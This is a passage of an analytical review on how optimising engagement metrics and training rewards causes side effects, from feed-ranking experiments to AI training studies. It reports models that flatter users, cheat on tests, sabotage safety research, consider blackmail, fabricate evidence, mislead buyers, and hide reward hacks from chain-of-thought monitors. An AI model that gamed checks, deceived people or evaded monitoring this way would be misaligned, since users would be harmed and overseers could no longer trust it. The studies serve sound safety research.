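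A more basic difficulty is that removing a ranked feed may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which feed they had used before, so some switched in each direction.

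People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of them found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

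A likely reason for the asymmetry is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. New users of the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. People who had used the ranked feed for years already followed such accounts, and kept following them after Gauthier and colleagues turned the ranking off. Another possible explanation, which the researchers cannot rule out, is that the 24% of users who had chosen a chronological feed differed from the others. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry.

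If the explanation is right, experiments that remove a ranking will underestimate its side effects. The direction of the effect may also be peculiar to X. Whether weighting replies and reposts favours conservatives depends on who is posting and how the owner has set up the system. Still, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts that researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politics before Elon Musk bought the company. Even the effect on engagement may vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that engagement rose in about a third of the months.

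### Reranking particular posts

Swapping the whole ranking for a chronological one changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Researchers can now use language models to classify posts as a page loads and move only certain kinds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with a browser extension, without the company's help. Their ten-day experiment took place before the 2024 American election and had 1,256 participants. After a three-day baseline, the extension moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's.

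Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 degrees relative to a control group, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes a small change sound large, and nobody knows whether the change would last. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

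The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change. *Science* published a later version in 2025, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with gentler feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they saw. A platform would therefore count the change as a loss if it measured total engagement, but might count it as a gain if it measured reactions per post.

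In a longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some of these favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one inserted news from credible sources with varied politics.

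Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They also reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. This is modest evidence, since the researchers had planned to test ten outcomes and one in twenty such tests passes by chance when there is no effect. It is more convincing because all five rankings moved the index in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result. The ranking that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones had the strongest effects.

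Under the new rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximising the time these people spent there, and at least some of the hostility in their feeds was not increasing it. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and posts that challenged political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience.

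### Users, other users and non-users

Optimising for engagement harms three groups. The user loses time and perhaps some peace of mind. Other users read posts written to rank highly, receive the angry replies that the ranking rewards, and start with a feed shaped by everyone else's habits. Non-users live with the platform's effects on politics and social life. The harm to non-users is an externality in the narrow sense. The harm to other users is harder to classify, because each has an arrangement with the platform but no say over how anyone else behaves there.

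Almost all the harms that the feed experiments measured were harms to users. None surveyed people who were not on the platform. Greater hostility among users affects those people only if it changes how users vote or treat them. The effects on voting are uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people left Facebook before the 2020 election. Fewer of them reported voting for Trump, on balance, but the difference fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

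A different kind of experiment gives better evidence about non-users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would usually infer that the platforms were worth at least that much to them. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of students across the university, including the participant's own. The average user would pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Students without accounts would pay more to have the others leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

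About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users in the study would have been better off if the platform did not exist. They stayed because anyone who left alone would miss out on what everyone else was doing. They are in the position of the two competing firms that both pollute. The threat of leaving is also a weak check on the company, because if leaving costs a user $59, the feed can get much worse before anyone goes, and the engagement figures will still look healthy. Cooper and Arnao blame weak competition for this and propose rules that would let people on different platforms reach one another, so that users could leave without losing touch.

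The students' answers do not show how much of the trap is due to ranking. People who are not on Instagram might feel just as left out if it showed posts in chronological order. A month without the app at one university is also limited evidence about a world without it, where students might have moved to a similar service.

### Polarised networks without engagement ranking

Some of what people blame on the engagement metric may come from social networks themselves. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a simple platform where language models playing American voters could post, repost and follow one another. The simulated users soon sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts attracted most of the attention, and posts from the more extreme users spread furthest.

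Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content an even greater advantage. Promoting posts that appealed across party lines reduced partisanship somewhat but concentrated attention further. None of the six solved all three problems. They attribute this to a loop in which people repost what moves them, others discover and follow accounts through those reposts, and the new connections determine what those followers see next.

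A simulation like this can show that a network can become polarised without engagement ranking, but not how much of the polarisation on X or Facebook would remain if those platforms stopped using it. The simulated voters may be more partisan than real ones, since a language model told to play a Republican has little else to base the character on. Unlike real users, they also never get bored or log off.

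The evidence that engagement metrics cause harm is strongest for the content of a feed. Changes to the ranking repeatedly altered how much anger, news and falsehood people saw, sometimes by half or more. The evidence is weaker for lasting changes in attitudes, where most effects were small or undetectable and the clearest one was in a direction that the formula alone would not have predicted. Removing the metric is also a poor test of its effects, because the followers, habits and writing styles it encouraged remain. But a company that knows the effect of a particular weight, as Facebook did with the angry emoji, can compare two rankings that both keep people engaged, and it can no longer call the harm accidental if it keeps the more harmful one.

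## Reward as the metric in model training

Training on a reward changes the model that writes the answers, whereas a feed chooses among posts that people have already written. Rewarding one kind of answer can therefore change behaviour that the reward never scored. Displacement and selection explain some of these changes. Others seem to need a third mechanism, in which behaviours that look unrelated share an *internal representation*, a pattern of activity inside the model that influences many different answers.

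### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

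OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

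Under the covariance rule, several changes that are each harmless alone can be harmful together. If a reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with any trait is the same weighted sum of the signals' covariances with that trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward had a covariance of −0.10 with flattery, so that training made flattery rarer, and that each of three changes adds 0.04. Any one change leaves the covariance at −0.06, so a developer who tests them one at a time finds nothing wrong. All three together raise it to +0.02, and training then makes flattery more common. OpenAI has not published the weights in its reward, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened, but the arithmetic is consistent with its account.

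Over-selection is therefore the most likely explanation. Users' approval measures quality with some error, and the error favours agreeable answers, so giving approval more weight selects for that error. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy with needless length as a surface feature that survives when developers compress many human preferences into one score. Displacement explains little, because a flattering answer takes no more computation than a frank one.

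OpenAI's pre-release tests of the update's skills and general behaviour looked good, and its safety tests concentrated on what a malicious user could do with the model. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

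The user trial was a poor check because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass. The testers' unease was the closest OpenAI had to a held-out measure, and the company overruled it. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

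Users bore most of the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts their number at 500 million a week, though neither statement estimates how many people the update harmed. If it harmed one in 100,000 users, that would be 5,000 people. The harm becomes an externality when a user takes the model's bad advice and a relative or colleague suffers as a result. OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which suggests a failure of direct alignment. A company training a model on sales or votes would have had less reason to withdraw it. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, much as YouTube had done with watch time.

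### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant responds to requests for Python help with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. The first contained secure code and had no such effect. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it behaved normally in the standard tests. Since the assistant's answers were the same, the code alone cannot have caused the spread. They suggested that the difference lies in what the code implies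 about its author, because hiding flaws from a user suggests malice, unlike supplying them on request.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this reframing and other remedies work less well than they appear to. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted malicious or otherwise misaligned answers. They asked the questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as Python text, which resembles the training data.

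| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would think nearly all these models safe. Most of the misalignment in GPT-4o also appeared with the smaller amount of harmful training data, and some appeared with only 5% insecure code. Individual questions show odd patterns that are not visible in the averages. For example, when a user offered to grant the model one wish, misaligned answers sometimes became rarer as the share of insecure code grew.

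The trigger for misaligned answers need not be technical. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Further training on good behaviour helps more. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the Python format, though this was ten times the rate for plain questions.

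Reframing the training task also leaves some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code framed as teaching material gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, as Betley and colleagues had found, but the rate was 7.1% when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o it was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

Developers can also reframe a task through *inoculation prompting*, which means adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable or expected, then removing it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a set of training examples that included 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. When the instruction "When roleplaying,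 adopt an unexpected character" was present in training and absent in testing, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often made the models identify as Hitler again.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on deliberately harmful examples, but they often reward models for passing tests that contain loopholes. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks of the kind used in production. The tasks allowed cheating, and the models were given hints about how to do it. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Of the remedies the researchers tried, inoculation prompting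 most reliably prevented cheating from leading to these other behaviours.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results on Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They built 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the answer it required. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

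The researchers then measured behaviour that they had never scored during training. In one scenario the model works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, so it has a motive to frame someone. In another it can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misaligned models. An automated auditor rated eight other kinds of misconduct. Misconduct rose at about the same time as cheating, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the researchers told models during training that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that never learned to.

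However, Jose and Stastny report that a second replication attempt, which Golechha and colleagues (2026) ran on other models, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The two studies differed in both training tasks and models, so it is unclear which difference matters. Small changes in wording might also matter, since earlier work found that complex traits need specific inoculation prompts.

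Cheating affects developers first because they have to repair the tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one training run, records 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. One collection of programming problems returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official solution in the project's history. The developers audited the tasks before training, but many flaws became apparent only as more capable models tried to maximise the reward.

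Reward hacking can also harm outsiders. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Hugging Face had not chosen the metric, so its loss was an externality in the narrow sense. The break-in was part of the cheating, so it is weak evidence that cheating makes a model malicious in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues did find cheating spreading to broader misbehaviour, but this has so far appeared mainly in tests, and no comparable case shows it harming the public.

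### Why narrow training might spread

Displacement can hardly explain these results. A model does not free up computation for writing code by praising Nazis, and Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models without a reward, so the models could not have shifted effort toward rewarded tasks.

Simple selection does not explain them either, because it acts only on answers that occur in training, and the insecure-code examples contained none about history or medicine. Something inside the model has to connect these subjects with the code.

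One proposal is that a character, or *persona*, links the insecure code to the model's other answers. In its first training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. The easiest way to make insecure code more probable may then be to make a malicious writer more probable, which would also affect answers about history. The same code had little effect when it was presented as teaching material and no longer implied malice, which supports this idea. Jose and Stastny also cite Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified internal features of a misaligned persona that control emergent misalignment. On this account, training still selects, but it selects a pattern inside the model, which then changes answers that training never sampled.

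The results from Dubiński and colleagues rule out the simplest version, in which training replaces one character with another. Their models behaved well or badly depending on a format or the mention of fish. The researchers suggest that models learn *conditional personas*, which appear only when certain cues are present. This explanation fits more of the evidence, but it is harder to refute, because a model that passes every test might still have a persona whose cue nobody has tried.

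Another possibility is that the spread of misconduct depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour. To try to change that association before reinforcement learning began, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. If misconduct spreads because a model associates cheating with bad people, this training should have prevented it.

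The model behaved worse in the runs with the documents. On a combined misconduct score, those four runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36. With so few runs, a complete separation in that direction would occur by chance about once in 126 times. Part of the gap may have existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more willing to use blackmail, but the result held without the blackmail test.

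In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions that the model had not previously connected with it. Models that learned to cheat then took those positions. Prior associations can therefore influence what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, but adding a new association is apparently easier than removing an old one. Jose and Stastny suspect that their favourable documents strengthened the old link between hacking and misalignment. If so, what a model says about a behaviour is a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

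Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, offer a rival explanation that does not assume malice. They argue that a model which learns many shortcuts also learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and to satisfy or deceive it as needed. This would explain why cheating on tests leads to tampering with oversight. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader when they had learned that the grader's preferences differed from the users'. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

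Reward seeking may contribute to the spread of misconduct in some models, but it cannot be the whole cause. In the Llama experiment, models trained with inoculation prompting also learned to exploit the evaluator, yet their misconduct did not rise. Reward seeking also cannot explain misconduct in models trained on insecure code, which imitated examples and had no evaluator to exploit.

Researchers have begun to look for the shared representation directly. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built *probes*, small programs that detect the signal in a model's internal activity. This shows that models represent something about cheating while they cheat. Testing whether the same signal produces the wider misconduct would require suppressing the signal and seeing whether the misconduct goes away.

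A shared representation is the best-supported explanation so far, though researchers disagree about what exactly the behaviours share. It also means that a developer may see only a flaw in a coding task and not think to look for harm elsewhere, such as to someone asking for medical advice. If the misbehaviour is conditional, a question phrased like the training data is enough to trigger it.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

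Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety, which developers could damage by the way they train models. Google later did so by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

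Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only those terms would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

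If the model began with 100 hacks, of which 11 were silent and 89 were discussed openly in its reasoning, and hacks increased in line with the associated features, it would end with 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. The number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the number of open ones would have fallen by about 10%, far less than the fall in hacking-related words. Someone reading the reasoning could still catch nearly two thirds of the hacks.

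Selection explains this case well. A model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one without mentioning it, but only the second option kept any reward the shortcut earned. Silent hacks already existed at the start, so training only had to make them more common. The odds that a hack was silent rose about 4.5-fold. In the selection formula, that increase requires an optimisation pressure of 1.5 if a silent hack scores one point more than an open one. Displacement explains the case poorly because mentioning a shortcut takes only a few words.

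The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on answers alone might have contributed to the decline by teaching the model to avoid mentioning hacking in both. Google's comparison makes this unlikely here. In a similar run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the direct penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from two small runs.

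Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy gives up some control over the reasoning to keep it informative. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist. It is unknown whether training pressure produced the ability.

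The accident did little harm, and only to the developer, because no one outside Google used the model. A released model would first harm users who received code that passed its tests without doing its job, and the developer would find no warning of this in the model's written reasoning. The public would also be at risk if the developer relied on that reasoning to catch an agent before it broke into someone else's computers.

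## Language models trained to win customers, voters and audiences

If a shop trains a language model on its customers' choices between sales pitches, profit, attention and reward become nearly the same metric, because each choice is a sale, a sign of interest and a training signal. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of training and concluded that models trained to win also learn to mislead. They describe the result as a bargain that trades alignment for competitive success.

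### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They told the models to stay faithful to the source when writing sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message and chose which to buy, vote for or like.

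The researchers used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. *Text feedback* also teaches the model to predict each character's thoughts about the two versions. Each trained model then competed against the same model before training on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. Each trained column in the table gives the figure for rejection fine-tuning first, then the figure for text feedback.

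| Harm | Model | Messages with harm, untrained | Messages with harm, trained | Win rate above 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 0.1, 0.5 |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% | 6.3, 5.9 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 2.4, 3.0 |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% | 4.2, 4.9 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 2.4, 3.0 |
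| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% | 4.2, 4.9 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 5.4, 7.5 |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% | 2.8, 2.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 5.4, 7.5 |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% | 2.8, 2.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 7.5% boost in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The audience preferred posts from the trained Qwen model in 57.5% of contests, compared with 50% for an even split, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but a smaller share of them contained disinformation.

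Some of the harm measures are crude. A message counts as disinformation if it contains any figure missing from the source, even a correct one, and as populism if it uses charged phrases such as "the system is broken". One post from a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. People who checked 20 examples of each harm agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16 to 18 of them.

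Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the rises were small. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Only the rises in Qwen's disinformation on social media are clearly too large to be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, although the 20 results are not independent because the two training methods share a baseline.

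### How much of the success came from misleading people

The word "bargain" implies that the models won because they misled people, but the abstract's figures support this less than they seem to. Its 6.3% increase in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

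When the results for the four trained sales models are matched correctly, the model that gained least in sales had the largest rise in misrepresentation, and the model that gained most had the smallest. Four models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but these results count against the idea of a bargain in which more deception brings more sales.

The harm rates also limit how much deception could have contributed to the gains. A message that wins every contest scores only 50 points above an even split. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback, so those pitches can account for at most 1.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. Similarly, posts with invented figures can account for at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the improvement came from honest messages, and a seller could block the false ones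 and keep most of the gain.

Populism could have contributed more, because it appeared in nearly a third of Qwen's trained campaign statements. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, and both populism and misrepresentation in sales rose in every comparison. But harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, even though the trained models' winning margins were larger in ten of twelve cases.

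The covariance rule can explain why harm might rise even when it doesn't cause a model's success. If customers like vivid pitches, and a model is more likely to invent details when it writes vividly, training will make invented details more common even if no customer cares about them.

Success in these contests is also relative. If two rival sellers both adopt the trained model, each wins half the customers again, but the customers now read more misleading pitches. As with the two polluting firms, one seller's restraint would not solve the problem. But a model supplier can impose a rule on everyone who uses its models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on campaign statements, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

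A misled customer is a party to the sale, so the customer's loss is not an externality under the narrow definition. In an election, the harm also reaches outsiders, because people who never read the campaign statements are still governed by the winner.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing minds

False claims remained rare in the sales pitches even after training. But they became routine when *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and rewarded it directly for changing someone's beliefs.

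The experiment used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. A larger model played a juror who could not see the list. After each of three arguments, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the correct format. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the reward did not depend on whether its arguments were true.

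With a stubborn juror whose belief began at 10%, training for 100 steps increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, for example, the trained prosecutor cited invented surveillance video from a public house. After training, fabrication appeared in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral juror who began at 50%.

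The models also fabricated more in tasks outside their training, when they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabricated claims more than doubled.

These figures probably overstate what would happen with a more suspicious audience. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object, so the prosecutor could invent a witness without risk and the invented witness was as useful as a real one. The experiment is better evidence of what a model learns when nobody can check its claims.

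### Which strategies changed the juror's mind

Wei and colleagues also measured which strategies the reward favoured. They listed 42 persuasion strategies and considered 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned. The misaligned ones included giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and *belief coercion*, which means telling the juror what to believe. They collected 8,800 trials under various instructions, some of which told the prosecutor to use only one named strategy. A model then recorded which strategies appeared in each trial.

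A simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some cases are easy to win whatever the prosecutor does. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions on the result, and subtracted both. If a trial would normally end at 0.6 given its case and set-up but ended at 0.8, it counts as +0.2. They adjusted the record of each strategy's use in the same way, then correlated the two sets of adjusted numbers.

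Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with belief in guilt, and they were also the three misaligned strategies that training increased most. Logical appeals and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point) also correlated positively with belief in guilt. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The training results cover only the misaligned strategies, so they do not show whether the honest ones also became more common.

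Under the covariance rule, how fast a strategy spreads depends on how much its use varies as well as on its correlation, so even a complete list of correlations would not be enough to predict which strategies spread fastest. Given equal correlations, a strategy used in half of all trials initially spreads about five times as fast as one used in 1% of them. Instructing a model to use each strategy in turn shows what a rare strategy can achieve, but not how rarely the model normally uses it.

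### What reduced the fabrication

Stricter instructions had little lasting effect. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies, the number of misaligned strategies per trial fell by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Training on honest example arguments before reinforcement learning reduced the number further, by up to 45%. Most of this improvement disappeared once the models began training on the juror's beliefs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it anyway.

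The researchers asked the models to judge whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models became worse at this as training went on, and they did worse in the prosecutor's role than when asked directly, so some fabrications seem to be mistakes rather than deliberate lies. But after extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

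The most effective single remedy was a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy in a trial. Like Pigou's tax, it deters a strategy unless the strategy's gain exceeds the penalty. Misaligned strategies fell by more than half in both models, but the shift in belief improved by only about 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger without the penalty and under the ordinary instructions. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model worked better. In the larger model, misaligned strategies fell by 60% and the shift in belief improved by 49%.

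The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counts each kind of strategy only once per trial. Inventing a second witness does not increase the penalty, so penalising each false claim separately might work better.

The measurement also has a weakness. The same model imposed the penalty and later counted the misaligned strategies, so the count was not a held-out measure. Part of the fall could reflect arguments that had become harder for that model to detect as misaligned. A human check of 30 trials, half of them from models trained with the penalty, makes this less worrying. The reviewers agreed with 95% of the verdicts, though they were reviewing the model's answers rather than judging the trials from scratch.

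### When dishonesty pays

In bargaining experiments, researchers can compare how honest a negotiator is with how much money it makes. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each round, both make an offer and can send a message with it. They trade once the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, at the price halfway between the two offers.

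In the first experiments, five untrained models often misled the other side without profiting from it. A seller who knew both sides' limits tended to mislead a buyer who knew only their own, yet the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the available gain. The buyers opened with such low offers that they came out ahead even after large concessions, while the sellers conceded too easily.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. A model trained as the seller raised its prices by 35% or 47% of the gap between the seller's and buyer's limits, depending on the training method. Its honesty, which another model rated from 0 to 4, fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. Under the harsher method, buyers on average paid slightly more than their own limit, so they would have been better off not buying. When one trained model played both sides, more negotiations failed. In one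 set-up, the total gain from trade fell from 90% to 83% of what was available.

The researchers removed the messages to test whether they mattered. One trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, but a buyer trained by the other method kept its advantage. A trained seller still got the same high prices, but its share of successful negotiations fell from 76% to 30%. The messages clearly helped some of these models, but they contained pleasantries as well as misleading claims, so the test does not show how much the misleading claims alone contributed.

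Other simulations also give conflicting results on whether misconduct pays. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose content in a simulated market. Telling them that their survival was at stake increased harmful choices by 14.8 percentage points on average, but agents that behaved ethically earned more.

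One reason for the disagreement may be that exaggeration helps sellers with poor products most, as a study of a market for software tools suggests. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) first ran ten real tools that claim to supply data from Amazon and ten that claim to supply it from Instagram, to find out which questions each could answer. Seller agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, instructed only to get selected more often. Buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone.

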